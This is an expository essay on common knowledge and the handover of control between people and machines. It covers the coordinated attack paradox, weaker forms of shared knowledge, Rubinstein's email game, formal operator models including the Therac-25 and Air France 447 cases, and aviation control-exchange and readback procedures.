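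Common knowledge is unattainable because all parties must acquire it at the same moment, not because it has infinitely many levels. *Common knowledge revisited* cites a result by Fischer and Immerman that if each party has only finitely many possible states, as any real computer does, then common knowledge is the same as $E^k$ for some large enough $k$. The impossibility proofs still apply to such systems, so even that finite level cannot be reached in them.

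One response is to give up on common knowledge among ordinary people. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts some of the arguments against it and reserves the notion for ideally rational people, who are different in kind from us. Theories about such people can then stand, but they do not predict what we do. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to predict an operator's behaviour, and the other responses are meant to avoid it.

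### Knowledge within a window of time

Most handovers can tolerate a short control gap or control overlap. Halpern and Moses therefore replace "everyone knows $p$" with "everyone knows $p$ at some point within a window of $\epsilon$ seconds around now", written $E^\epsilon p$. Common knowledge within a time window, $C^\epsilon p$, is the greatest solution of

$$X = E^\epsilon(p \wedge X),$$

which is the fixed-point definition of common knowledge with $E^\epsilon$ in place of $E$. R2 and D2 have this state of knowledge as soon as R2 sends the message, because both will know of it within $\epsilon$ seconds, both will know that too within the same window, and so on.

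Simultaneous action requires common knowledge, while acting within $\epsilon$ seconds of each other requires time-window common knowledge. If messengers always arrive within an hour and the generals can accept attacks up to an hour apart, General A can attack as soon as he sends the order, and General B can attack when he receives it.

A handover can work in the same way. Suppose a link always delivers within 0.3 seconds and the receiver takes control as soon as it gets the offer. If the giver lets go when it sends the offer, there may be a gap of up to 0.3 seconds in which neither has control. If the giver instead waits 0.3 seconds after sending the offer before letting go, there is no gap, but both may have control for up to 0.3 seconds. The giver needs no acknowledgement in either case.

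Time-window common knowledge of a fact implies only that the fact is true at some point within $\epsilon$ seconds of now, not that it is true now. For example, "The driver's hands are on the wheel" can be true at one end of the window and false at the other. It is safer to share a timestamped fact, such as "The driver's hands were on the wheel at 14:00:03", because it stays true once it is true.

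Second, a takeover request to a person does not always arrive within a fixed time. It arrives only when they notice it, and there is no firm limit on how long a sleeping driver may take to do so. By Theorem 11, messages with no limit on their delay cannot create time-window common knowledge that would not also have existed if no messages had been sent. A designer can still choose a deadline that nearly all drivers meet, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic.

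### An agreed time on each party's own clock

If the parties have reasonably good clocks, they can keep any gap or overlap in control shorter than the spread of the message delays. Suppose the link delivers within 0.3 seconds and the clocks never differ by more than 0.05 seconds. At 14:00:00.00 on its own clock, the giver sends the message "Control passes at 14:00:00.35". The message arrives no later than 14:00:00.35 on the receiver's clock, and each party acts when its own clock reaches that time. The gap or overlap is at most 0.05 seconds.

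They share timestamped common knowledge. Everyone knows the fact at time $T$ on their own clock, everyone knows at time $T$ on their own clock that everyone does, and so on. Halpern and Moses show that its strength depends on how closely the clocks agree. If the clocks always agree exactly, it is ordinary common knowledge at time $T$. If they are always within $\epsilon$ of each other, it implies common knowledge within a window of $\epsilon$.

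The "clock" can also be a count of steps. If the parties finish the numbered phases of a procedure at slightly different moments, they can still have timestamped common knowledge, with "the end of phase 2" as the timestamp. A checklist that both parties work through can serve as this kind of clock.

If the only guarantee is that every clock eventually reaches $T$, timestamped common knowledge still implies eventual common knowledge, in which each party eventually knows the fact, with no deadline. The generals need this kind of knowledge if they require only that when one attacks, the other eventually attacks too. It is too weak for steering a car, though it may be enough for updating a record of who was responsible during a shift.

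Eventual common knowledge also shows why these definitions use a fixed point instead of a list of levels. If General A favours an attack, and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever without losing any, then every finite level of "everyone will eventually know" holds from the start, but eventual common knowledge of A's wish never does. There is never a moment when either general could safely rely on all the levels.

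### When messages can be lost

Sending an offer over a channel that may lose it cannot create any of these three states. Halpern and Moses prove in Theorem 9 that if time-window or eventual common knowledge of a fact would never hold when no messages arrive, then it never holds however many arrive. Sending the offer cannot create timestamped common knowledge either, at least if every clock is certain to reach $T$, because timestamped common knowledge would then imply eventual common knowledge.

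The theorem allows for facts that silence can convey, and Halpern and Moses describe one. R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronised clocks. Each sends "OK" at tick 0, and at every later tick $k$ sends "OK" again only if it has received $k$ "OK"s by then. If one of R2's messages fails to reach D2 in time, D2 stops sending, and R2 notices the missing "OK" by the next tick. The fact that a message has failed is therefore common knowledge within a window of one tick, even though the channel is unreliable.

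This is useful for a remotely operated vehicle. If the vehicle and the operator's console exchange such a signal ten times a second, and both treat a missed signal as the end of remote control, they will act on it within a tenth of a second of each other. Control can therefore return to the vehicle in a coordinated way when an unreliable link fails, although such a link cannot guarantee a coordinated transfer on request. The vehicle must be able to do something safe by itself.

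### Acting as if a fact were common knowledge

Another answer to the paradox is that the parties can sometimes treat a fact as common knowledge when it is not. Suppose R2 acts as if the message were common knowledge from the moment R2 sends it, and D2 does so from the moment D2 receives it. R2 may be wrong for up to $\epsilon$ seconds. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database whose copies at several sites briefly disagree each time somebody records a transaction.

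Halpern and Moses call a way of assigning beliefs to the parties "internally knowledge consistent" if no party ever observes anything inconsistent with its beliefs. For example, the children in the muddy children puzzle can assume that they all heard their father at the same instant, because nothing in the game will reveal that they heard him a few milliseconds apart.

This standard is too low to use alone for a handover. Suppose the giver sends one offer over an unreliable channel, assumes that the receiver has taken control, and switches itself off, but the offer never arrives. The receiver believes that no offer was made. Neither observes anything that contradicts its belief, so their beliefs are internally consistent even though neither is in control.

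*Common knowledge revisited* shows that whether common knowledge is attainable depends on how finely a model divides time. In a model that counts only rounds of questions and answers, the muddy children attain it. In a finer model, where each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to process what the father says, they do not. The coarse model is still adequate if the finer one also meets the specification of interest. It is adequate if the specification is that each child says "yes" exactly when she knows that she is muddy, but not if the children must also answer at the same instant.

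A handover specification should therefore state the longest gap and the longest overlap it allows. If it allows half a second and the parties' timing differs by at most 10 milliseconds, a designer can treat the transfer as instantaneous and reason as if it were common knowledge. The designer can't do this if the specification requires exactly one controller at every instant. Dividing time more coarsely doesn't help with lost messages either, because a message that never arrives is missing however long the intervals are.

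### Tying knowledge to each party's own event

Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition that ties each party's knowledge to an event that party can observe, rather than to a shared moment. Suppose a car's takeover request always reaches the driver eventually. When the car sends the request, it knows that the driver will know about it once she receives it. She will then know that the car knew this when it sent the request, the car knows that she will know that, and so on without end. The request is then common knowledge between the car at sending and the driver at receipt, however much time passes between the two.

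Formally, let $\psi_M$ be an event that the machine can observe and $\psi_H$ one that the operator can observe. "Everyone knows $p$" now means that each event occurs at some time, that the machine knows $p$ whenever $\psi_M$ occurs, and that the operator knows $p$ whenever $\psi_H$ occurs. Common knowledge is still defined by repeating "everyone knows" without end. In settings where knowledge does not change over time, this definition agrees with the old one.

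The new condition is much easier to meet. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the content of a message becomes common knowledge in this sense if and only if sending and receiving it "co-occur", meaning that in every possible course of events either both happen or neither does. Their example is a carrier pigeon that takes seven to eight hours to arrive but never gets lost.

The definition is also strong enough to coordinate action. In another of their examples, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, the first general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary to the second, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense would come too late. Under the new definition, the first general can begin preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second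 can begin when the emissary arrives.

An eight-hour delay, as in the pigeon example, would leave a very long control gap, so the shared fact in a handover needs to include the timing, which the definition permits. Gonczarowski and Moses analyse a family of games in which each player has a deadline for starting an attack and a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. In the best equilibrium, each player attacks as soon as she knows it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that the attack can succeed and that both players' events fall before their deadlines. For a handover, the shared fact could be that the operator starts steering before the car stops.

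All of this depends on guaranteed delivery. If the request might never reach the driver, sending and receiving it do not co-occur, and the new definition fails along with the others.

### Common belief to a stated degree

When a channel can lose messages, the useful way to weaken common knowledge is to require less certainty from the parties. A party $p$-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least $p$. A fact is common $p$-belief if everyone $p$-believes it, everyone $p$-believes that everyone does, and so on. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced the idea in 1989, together with a finite test for it. If everyone $p$-believes an event whenever it occurs, then the event is common $p$-belief whenever it occurs, and so is anything that follows from it.

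The channel in the earlier example loses each message with probability 0.1. The giver uses it to send one offer of control and expects no reply. Whenever the offer arrives, the receiver is certain that it has arrived, and the giver assigns this a probability of 0.9. The offer's arrival therefore passes the test, and it is common 0.9-belief that the offer has arrived. One delivered message is enough to establish 0.9-belief at every level, whereas no number of messages could establish knowledge at every level.

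If the receiver sends an acknowledgement and both messages arrive, the giver is certain that they did, but the receiver assigns a probability of only 0.9 to the arrival of the acknowledgement. The degree of common belief is still 0.9. The acknowledgement has only moved the doubt from the giver to the receiver, and the parties are less likely to reach this state because two messages have to arrive instead of one.

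Repeating a message raises the degree of common belief. If the receiver sends three copies of the acknowledgement, the parties have common 0.999-belief when the offer and at least one copy arrive. Even a single acknowledgement is still useful for preventing a control gap.

### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, also from 1989, seems to show that a great many confirmations can be useless. Unlike the generals, who refused any risk of attacking alone, Rubinstein's players are willing to take risks, but they still fail to coordinate.

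Two players each choose whether to *stay* with the usual arrangement or *switch* to another. Conditions are normal with probability 0.8 and changed with probability 0.2. The players want to stay in normal conditions and switch in changed ones, but switching alone is costly. The following payoffs are one example of the kind he considers:

| Choices | Conditions normal | Conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
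| Both stay | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both switch | 0 each | 1 each |
| Only one switches | −2 for the one who switches, 0 for the other | −2 for the one who switches, 0 for the other |

Only Player 1 observes the conditions. If they have changed, her computer automatically sends a message to Player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 0.01 probability of failing to arrive, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

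Suppose that Player 1 stays when conditions are normal. Then neither player ever switches:

1. If Player 2's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are normal or the first message went astray. The probabilities before the game are 0.8 and $0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$, so he is more than 99 percent sure that conditions are normal. Player 1 stays in normal conditions, so he stays too.
2. If Player 1's computer has sent one message, she knows that conditions have changed, but she has had no confirmation. Either her message was lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The chance that her own message was lost is therefore $0.01/0.0199$, or about 50.25 percent, and in that case Player 2 stays. Even if he switches in the other case, switching gives her an average of at most $0.5025 \times (-2) + 0.4975 \times 1 \approx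 -0.51$. Staying gives her 0, so she stays.
3. If Player 2's computer has sent one message, he faces the same choice. It is slightly more likely that his confirmation was lost than that her next message was, and step 2 showed that she stays if it was lost. So he stays.

The same step applies to two messages, three messages and every higher number. Both players earn 0.8 on average, the same as they would without computers, whereas they could earn 1 every time with common knowledge of the conditions.

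Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a player who saw the number 17 on the screen would stay. Experiments can test whether people reason this way, but other replies accept the players' reasoning.

The endless confirmations cause the trouble. With these payoffs, switching is worthwhile if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to switch. In the original game, the change in conditions is never common $p$-belief for any $p$ above 0.4975, because whoever sent the last message thinks it was probably lost. Suppose instead that Player 1's computer sends only one message, with no confirmations. If the message arrives, its arrival is common 0.99-belief. Player 1 can now switch whenever conditions change, and Player 2 whenever he gets the message. Neither would gain by doing anything else, and they earn 0.994 and 0.998 on average, which is more than they would earn with ninety-nine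 further confirmations.

The result also depends on the loss from switching alone. If that loss were 0.5 instead of 2, Player 1 would gain by switching after one unconfirmed message, as long as Player 2 switches whenever he has received one. The argument would then stop at step 2. This reply helps less with a handover in which acting alone could cause a crash.

Monderer and Samet's work suggests a third reply, which is to look at how much a player would lose by ignoring the argument. Suppose both players commit beforehand to switching if their own computer has sent at least one message. They fail to coordinate only when the first message is lost, which happens in 0.2 percent of games. Player 1 could still gain by staying after one unconfirmed message, but averaged over all games the gain is only about 0.002. A designer who writes both parties' rules in advance can ignore such a small gain.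 An operator who is free to reconsider when no confirmation arrives might not, and Player 2 would have to allow for that.

Gonczarowski and Moses distinguish Rubinstein's game from the timing paradox. They argue that two people shaking hands have common knowledge for all practical purposes, even though they lack it under the old definition. The players in Rubinstein's game lack it both in practice and under Gonczarowski and Moses's definition. They mention a related notion by Friedenberg and Halpern that does hold in the game. It concerns what each party believes "if and when it acts", so it does not require that the other party ever act.

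A handover over an unreliable link should therefore use a small, fixed number of different messages and send several copies of the most important ones. Whoever sends the last message can't be sure it arrived, so the sender should be the party that can most safely act alone. This is the party receiving control if having nobody in control is worse than having both parties in control at once.

The table lists what a handover may require, along with the state of knowledge and the channel each requirement needs. A message's delay includes any time a person takes to notice it.

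| What the handover requires | State of knowledge | Channel and clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties act at exactly the same instant | Common knowledge | Every message arrives after an exactly known delay; or within a known limit, if it states when it was sent and both parties read one clock |
| Both act within a fixed window | Time-window common knowledge | Every message arrives within a known limit |
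| Both act at an agreed time on their own clocks | Timestamped common knowledge | Every message arrives within a known limit, and the clocks differ by no more than a known amount |
| If one acts, the other does so eventually | Eventual common knowledge | Every message arrives, with no limit on the delay |
| Each acts on its own event, and neither event happens without the other | Common knowledge tied to events | Every message arrives; any deadline also needs a limit on the delay |
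| Both fall back to a safe plan soon after the link fails | Time-window common knowledge of the failure | Messages may be lost, but the parties exchange regular signals and their clocks agree |
| If one acts, the other very probably does too | Common $p$-belief | Messages may be lost, with a known probability |

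## Formal models of what an operator knows about a machine

A message that always arrives on time is of little use if it is ambiguous. A car that records a tug on the steering wheel may be unable to tell whether the driver meant it. A driver who reads "Assist" on the dashboard may not know which of several modes it means. Epistemic logic can analyse such cases, but few people have used it to do so. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, found very little work on operators' knowledge and belief compared with their tasks and workload. They suggest that the modelling tools are unintuitive for people who know the machines, and that there are few efficient programs for checking the models.

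### An alarm clock with no display

Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study a person and an AI assistant with access to the same alarm clock. The clock has a reset button, which always turns the alarm off, and an on/off button, which toggles it, but no light to show whether the alarm is on. The person may have rolled onto a button in her sleep, so in the morning she does not know the alarm's state. After that she knows which buttons she presses but never sees the result. The AI can read the alarm's state at every step, but it cannot press the buttons or detect which one she pressed. They have no other way to communicate.

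Suppose the alarm is off and the operator presses reset. She and the AI now both know that it is off. The AI also knows that she knows, because the alarm stayed off, and the on/off button would have turned it on. But for all she knows, the alarm was on before. In that case the AI would have seen it go from on to off, which either button could have caused. It could not then tell whether she knew the alarm was off, because she would not know that if she had pressed the on/off button. So she does not know that the AI knows that she knows.

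With $H$ for the person and $M$ for the AI, the possible histories form a chain:

*off, reset, off* —$H$— *on, reset, off* —$M$— *on, toggle, off* —$H$— *off, toggle, on*

The alarm is on only in the last history, three steps from the actual one, so $E^2$ of "the alarm is off" holds and $E^3$ fails. If she presses reset again, the nearest history in which the alarm is on is five steps away:

*off, reset, off, reset, off* —$H$— *on, reset, off, reset, off* —$M$— *on, toggle, off, reset, off* —$H$— *off, toggle, on, reset, off* —$M$— *off, toggle, on, toggle, off* —$H$— *on, toggle, off, toggle, on*

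Each further reset adds two steps to the chain. Farestam and Gurov's theorem is that $E^{2n}$ holds and $E^{2n+1}$ fails for every history with $n$ resets. But if the alarm was on in the morning, the depth is one level less, because the actual history is then the second in the chain. In both cases the depth is finite however often she resets the alarm, so it never becomes common knowledge that the alarm is off.

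They add that five presses would trick an AI that can reason only to depth ten into an incorrect state of knowledge. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because if the alarm was off in the morning, all ten levels are true after five presses. The AI is mistaken only if it infers from them that the higher levels are true too.

Farestam and Gurov do not consider a clock with a light, but their definitions settle what would happen. Suppose a light always shows the alarm's state, and the rules of the game say that she sees it. Neither party then ever confuses a history that ends in *off* with one that ends in *on*. Both know that the alarm is off whenever it is off, which meets the finite test for common knowledge, so it is common knowledge before she has pressed anything. The AI may still not know which button she uses later, but this no longer matters. (This ignores the slightly uncertain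 delay of any real light.)

The AI must also know that she can see the light. If it cannot rule out that the clock is an older model without a light, $E$ holds but $E^2$ fails, much as in the dashboard example, where the operator was unsure whether the car had a camera.

The same problem arises when the same pull of a stalk turns steering assistance on or off. The car records that assistance is off, but not whether the driver knows it. A separate "off" control would help the driver know, and a display the driver is certain to see would also let the car record that the driver knows.

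### Checking whether a display shows enough

The alarm has only two states, so one light can show both. Most automation has far more internal states than a display could usefully show, so a designer has to decide which states can share a label. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for checking such decisions in 2002. It starts from a model of the machine, a list of the distinctions the operator's task requires, the display, and the account of the machine that the operator learns from training or a manual. The analyst then runs the machine model and the operator's account side by side and looks for any point where they conflict.

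Here is a small invented example, a car with one button for steering assistance:

| Machine's state | Dashboard | After a tug on the wheel | After a press of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | "Manual" | Manual | Camera only |
| Camera and map | "Assist" | Camera and map | Manual |
| Camera only | "Assist" | Camera only | Manual |
| Camera impaired | "Assist" | Manual | Manual |

The car switches between the three "Assist" states by itself as map coverage and glare change. According to the driver's manual, assistance resumes after a tug on the wheel.

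In *Camera only*, the driver correctly expects assistance to resume after a tug on the wheel. Low sun then puts the car into *Camera impaired*, but the dashboard does not change. The driver tugs the wheel to avoid a pothole and lets go. The car is now in *Manual*, but the driver believes it is still in "Assist", so nobody is steering. The dashboard has changed to "Manual", but the driver has no reason to look at it. If the manual said instead that assistance might or might not resume, the driver would not hold a false belief but still could not predict what the car will do.

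The driver can know what a tug will do only if it does the same thing in every state with the same label. *Camera impaired* therefore needs its own label. The other two "Assist" states can share one because every action by the driver has the same visible result in both, so three labels are enough for the four states. The designer could also keep the display as it is and change the car so that a tug always has the same effect. Degani and Heymann later worked on generating an adequate display automatically from a model of the machine.

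The check uses the manual's account of the car, not the driver's own understanding, so passing it does not show that drivers will understand the car. Wang and Pinto describe a proposal to build the operator's account from questionnaires and refine it step by step, but they say that extracting an accurate one remains a challenge. The check also does not cover what the car can know about the driver.

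### What follows from the display and what the operator holds

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, separate two things that an operator might be said to know. One is everything that follows from her information, which is the usual $K_H$. The other is the limited set of things she in fact holds, which they call bounded knowledge and write $\hat K_H$. They build it up in three tiers:

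1. *Explicit knowledge* is what the interface tells her.
2. *Automatic knowledge* is what she sees from it at once, such as which of two displayed numbers is larger.
3. *Deductions* come from a fixed list of rules that she has learned. She applies each rule once, to facts from the first two tiers, and cannot use its conclusion in another rule.

Suppose a dashboard shows a speed of 70 and a limit for steering assistance of 60. The driver sees at once that the car is above the limit. She has learned that the car does not steer above the limit and that she must steer when the car does not. In one round of deduction she concludes that the car is not steering, but she would need a second round to conclude that she must steer. So $K_H$ of "I must steer" holds and $\hat K_H$ of it fails. Training could teach her the direct rule that she must steer when the car is above the limit, or the dashboard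 could display "Steer now".

Unlike $K_H$, bounded knowledge can be false, because an indicator may be faulty or a rule wrong. Moses and Shamo call a model *sound* if everything on the first two tiers is always true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. It is *adequate* if it is sound and the operator also boundedly knows, in every unacceptable state, that something is wrong. They prove that in a sound model

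$$\hat K_H\,\varphi \rightarrow K_H\,\varphi.$$

The operator's bounded knowledge depends only on her own state, so it is the same in every situation she cannot distinguish from the actual one. In a sound model, everything she boundedly knows is true in all of those situations, which is what $K_H$ requires by definition.

The theorem is most useful for showing what an operator cannot know. If a fact does not follow from her information, no sound set of rules will let her know it, however good her training. A designer can therefore reject an interface on these grounds without a theory of how operators think.

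Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment values and then went back and changed some of them so quickly that the machine didn't register the change. It used the old values even though the screen showed the new ones.

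In the model, the operator's state consists of what the screen shows about the data and whether the machine is not ready, ready or treating. The machine may process only the original values and give the wrong dose, or process the original values and then the edited ones and give the right dose. Once treatment has begun, the operator's state is the same in both cases, so she does not know that anything is wrong in the first. The theorem therefore implies that no model of her knowledge can be adequate for this design. Moses and Shamo propose that an edit should block treatment and turn the ready indicator red until the machine has processed the new values. They argue that this makes the operator's knowledge sound and adequate.

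The proof depends on the assumption that the operator has no memory. In the harmless case, the machine had finished with the original values before she edited them, so an operator who remembered the order of events could perhaps have told the two cases apart. But she would also have needed to know that the order mattered, and nothing on the interface suggested it. I therefore read the result as a strong criticism of the interface, but as weaker evidence that no operator could have told the cases apart.

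Moses and Shamo leave two questions to later work: what the machine knows about the operator, and what common knowledge between the two would mean.

### People do not draw every consequence

Bounded knowledge is a response to the main objection to using epistemic logic for people, that it assumes logical omniscience. Moses and Shamo cite Kurt Konolige's remark that a chess player with unlimited powers of reasoning would know the outcome of a match right after the first move. The person with the alarm clock has such powers, and after five resets she may have ten levels of nested knowledge, far beyond the three or four at which Clark and Marshall thought people start to struggle.

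The impossibility results still hold despite the objection, because the model gives an upper bound on what people know. Reassuring results are much less secure. A proof that a driver could work out from the dashboard that the car has stopped steering gives little reason to think the driver would do so in two seconds.

Wang and Pinto list several repairs. One adds "impossible worlds", situations in which the laws of logic fail, so that an agent can know two facts without knowing what they imply together. Another, called algorithmic knowledge, treats a fact as known only if some stated procedure can compute it from the agent's data. A third replaces classical logic with a weaker one. Other researchers have extended epistemic logic to cover forgetting.

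All of these approaches require the modeller to choose something, such as which impossible worlds to allow or which procedure the operator follows. The three tiers do too, because Moses and Shamo do not specify how many deductions an operator can make in one round, or when she might manage a second deduction. Modellers cannot derive these numbers from logic, so they have to get them from experiments with operators.

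### Working back from an unsafe action

A machine can also draw conclusions about an operator from her actions. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018) develops a logic for this by extending an earlier "agent safety logic" for single pilots. The extended logic distinguishes knowledge from belief, and actions from safe actions. Let $s$ be the conditions under which some control input is safe, and suppose a pilot makes the input when $s$ is false.

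1. The logic assumes that pilots make an input only if they believe it is safe. So the pilot believes $s$.
2. Nobody can know something false, so he does not know $s$.
3. The logic also assumes that anyone who believes $s$ believes that he knows it. If he knew that he did not know $s$, he would believe that too, and his beliefs would contradict each other. The logic does not allow this, so he does not know that he does not know $s$.

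Ahrenbach's main case is the start of the Air France 447 accident. Ice had probably blocked an airspeed probe, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without some of the usual protections against a stall. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach assumes that this input is safe only in the normal mode with consistent airspeed readings. He uses Coq, a program for checking proofs, to confirm that the pilot did not know he lacked information about the mode and the readings.

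Step 1 is the weak point. A startled pilot might pull back without any belief about the mode, or might choose an input he thinks is dangerous because the alternatives look worse. Ahrenbach considers a mistaken belief in the normal mode the only explanation, but the logic excludes the others by assumption. He reaches the same conclusion about two other crashes, but this adds no independent support, because the logic gives that conclusion for any unsafe input. Wang and Pinto describe a different logic, with degrees of belief, which reproduced the finding that the pilots believed none of the cockpit displays just before the Air France crash. This result also reconstructs a known accident rather than predicting one.

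The logic also still idealises pilots by treating them as drawing every conclusion that follows from what they know, although it no longer assumes that people are aware of everything they do not know.

Ahrenbach wants to build a monitor that detects unsafe inputs, infers which readings the pilot has missed, and dims the less important displays until the inputs improve. He also suggests that when two pilots make conflicting inputs, the computer could infer that neither is aware of what the other is doing. Such inferences would be useful in a handover because they give the machine evidence about what the operator knows, which Degani and Heymann's check does not provide. However, the machine gets this evidence only after somebody has done something unsafe.

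### Common ground that needs constant repair

Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods gave a quite different account in 2005, based on how people work together. They describe common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners in a joint activity share and rely on. It is never complete, and it decays as the situation changes, so the partners have to keep testing, updating and repairing it. They commit to doing this when they agree to work together.

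They describe a typical way in which it breaks down. One partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realise he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask, and the first partner takes his silence as confirmation. Like Ahrenbach's pilot, the second partner does not know that he does not know. The logic makes it easy to see the first partner's mistake, which is to treat the silence as evidence when the second partner would have been silent whether or not he knew.

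In the formal models, the remedy is to change the display or the procedure so that the two situations no longer look alike. Klein and colleagues expect some misunderstandings to survive any design, so they put more weight on how the partners catch them, such as by announcing what they are about to do and watching for signs of surprise. These checks take time and attention, and people cannot make them constantly.

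A designer needs both formal models and prompts to the driver to make a handover work. No list of modes will cover every way a driver can misread a car, so the car should prompt the driver when the steering doesn't match that of someone in control. But if she can dismiss the prompt with an absent-minded tap, the car records the same response whether or not she understood it. The designer can use formal models to find that fault before the car is built.

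## Spoken procedures and how often they fail in recorded operations

A pilot can say "roger" without paying attention, just as a driver can tap a screen without paying attention. Aviation has two procedures that give better evidence that a message was understood. Pilots who share a set of controls use a three-step exchange to settle who is flying, and pilots who receive instructions by radio read them back to the controller. Designers can use both as models for handovers between people and machines. Researchers have listened to many hours of recorded read-backs and counted how often they go wrong.

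### The three-step exchange of flight controls

A training aircraft has working controls at both seats, so the controls themselves don't determine who is flying. Misunderstandings about who is flying, particularly between students and instructors, have led to numerous accidents, according to *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular. It recommends three spoken statements for handing over control.

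Suppose an instructor is giving control to a student. Both hear every word, but neither can rule out that headset noise made the other miss the latest message. Let $p$ be the fact that the instructor has offered control.

| Utterance | What the hearer now knows | What the speaker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor: "You have the flight controls." | The student knows $p$: $K_S\,p$ | Whether the student heard the offer |
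| Student: "I have the flight controls." | The instructor knows that the student knows: $K_I K_S\,p$ | Whether the instructor heard the reply |
| Instructor: "You have the flight controls." | The student knows that the instructor knows that the student knows: $K_S K_I K_S\,p$ | Whether the student heard the confirmation |

At the end, $E^3 p$ holds but $E^4 p$ does not. A fourth utterance would only shift the doubt back to the student, because no number of acknowledgements can remove it.

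The second utterance prevents a control gap if the giver waits for it. The FAA tells a student who is returning control to keep flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls." The third utterance mainly helps the receiver. A student who hears it knows that the instructor took the reply as an acceptance and should have let go of the controls. A student who doesn't hear it can keep flying and ask.

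In an emergency there is no time for an offer, so the instructor takes the controls and calmly announces it, and the student has to let go. The FAA warns that anxious students can be "incredibly strong", so it is also dangerous here for both pilots to be on the controls at once. The FAA expects students who have practised the exchange from the start to give up control more promptly.

The FAA adds a visual check because two pilots could say all the right words while neither was holding the stick. Looking at the other pilot's hands gives evidence about physical control that does not depend on the intercom. The 1995 circular recommends the check, and the FAA's later *Airplane Flying Handbook* makes it part of the procedure. The check can show that the receiver has not taken hold of the controls, but it cannot show who is flying, because both pilots may have their hands on the controls during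 an ordinary lesson. The student follows along on the controls while the instructor demonstrates, and then they swap roles.

The fixed wording keeps the exchange from starting by accident. Garrison, in *I've got it, you've got it, who's got it?*, describes a controller warning a crew about another aircraft ahead. The instructor says "I've got it", meaning that he sees the other aircraft, and the student lets go of the controls. Garrison, a retired airline captain, thinks the exact words are unimportant as long as both pilots have agreed on them, and he accepts "I have the airplane". The U.S. Navy training manual *T-34C Contact* is stricter, requiring pilots to say "controls" and forbidding "it", "aircraft" and "command". The manual doesn't explain the choice, but "aircraft" could refer to other traffic, and a captain can be in command while somebody else flies. A Navy pilot also flies with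 many strangers and can't agree on a phrase with each of them in advance.

In the briefing before flight, the pilots agree on what the words mean while both have time for questions. They can also agree on signals for when speech fails. Garrison, for example, has relied on a firm punch to the student's arm during spin recoveries. Without a briefing, the phrases in the table might not convey the knowledge listed beside them.

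The FAA calls the exchange "a proven procedure", but neither text gives figures for how often it fails or how many accidents it prevents. The data on read-backs are much better because read-backs go out over a recorded radio channel.

### Read-back and hear-back

The International Civil Aviation Organization requires pilots to read back the safety-related parts of an instruction, which are listed in Annex 11 to its founding convention. They include route clearances; any instruction to enter, cross, land on, take off from or hold short of a runway; and altimeter settings, transponder codes, levels, headings and speeds. Pilots may acknowledge other instructions differently if they make clear that they have understood and will comply. In the step called the hear-back, the controller must listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy at once.

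An error can pass through this procedure as follows:

1. The controller tells a pilot to climb to flight level 250, which is roughly 25,000 feet.
2. The pilot hears 350, and reads back 350.
3. The controller, who is already planning the next instruction, hears the 250 she expects.
4. She says nothing more about it and calls another aircraft.
5. The pilot takes her silence as confirmation and climbs to 350.

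The controller gives an instruction and the pilot reads it back. The controller says nothing if the read-back is correct, so the pilot hears the same silence whether the controller has approved the read-back or missed an error in it. When the controller misses an error, the pilot and controller each have a false belief about what the other knows.

An uncorrected readback error does not always lead to a wrong manoeuvre. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that the pilot may have either misheard the instruction or understood it and misspoken. The controller can't tell which from the words alone.

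### Why people stop confirming

Clark and Brennan's account of conversation explains why silence is usually enough. They use "grounding" to mean the process of establishing that a listener has understood. A speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The speaker might have to acknowledge that evidence in turn, so the exchange could go on forever, like the generals' messages. People avoid this by accepting weaker evidence at each step. For example, a listener may nod at a remark, and the speaker acknowledges the nod by carrying on.

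A speaker and listener stop confirming a message when both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes, and they try to reach that point with as little joint effort as possible. How much they confirm therefore depends on the purpose. A caller writing down a telephone number will often repeat it digit by digit, but people don't usually repeat a joke to show that they understood it.

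The read-back rule sets a high standard in advance so that a tired pilot and a busy controller don't have to choose one themselves, but they still lower it at times. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, found that pilots gave a full read-back of 71 percent of clearances and a partial one of 12 percent. In another 6 percent they replied only with something like "roger", which Cardosi notes is often necessary when the frequency is very busy.

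In one of her recordings, a controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, and the pilot read back 2,000. The controller missed the 10,000-foot error and went on to give the local altimeter setting. In ordinary conversation, a relevant next remark is good evidence that the last one was fine, but here that evidence was misleading.

Clark and Brennan explain when people stop seeking evidence that they have understood each other. Whether it is safe to stop at that point depends on how often the evidence misleads them.

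### What the recordings show

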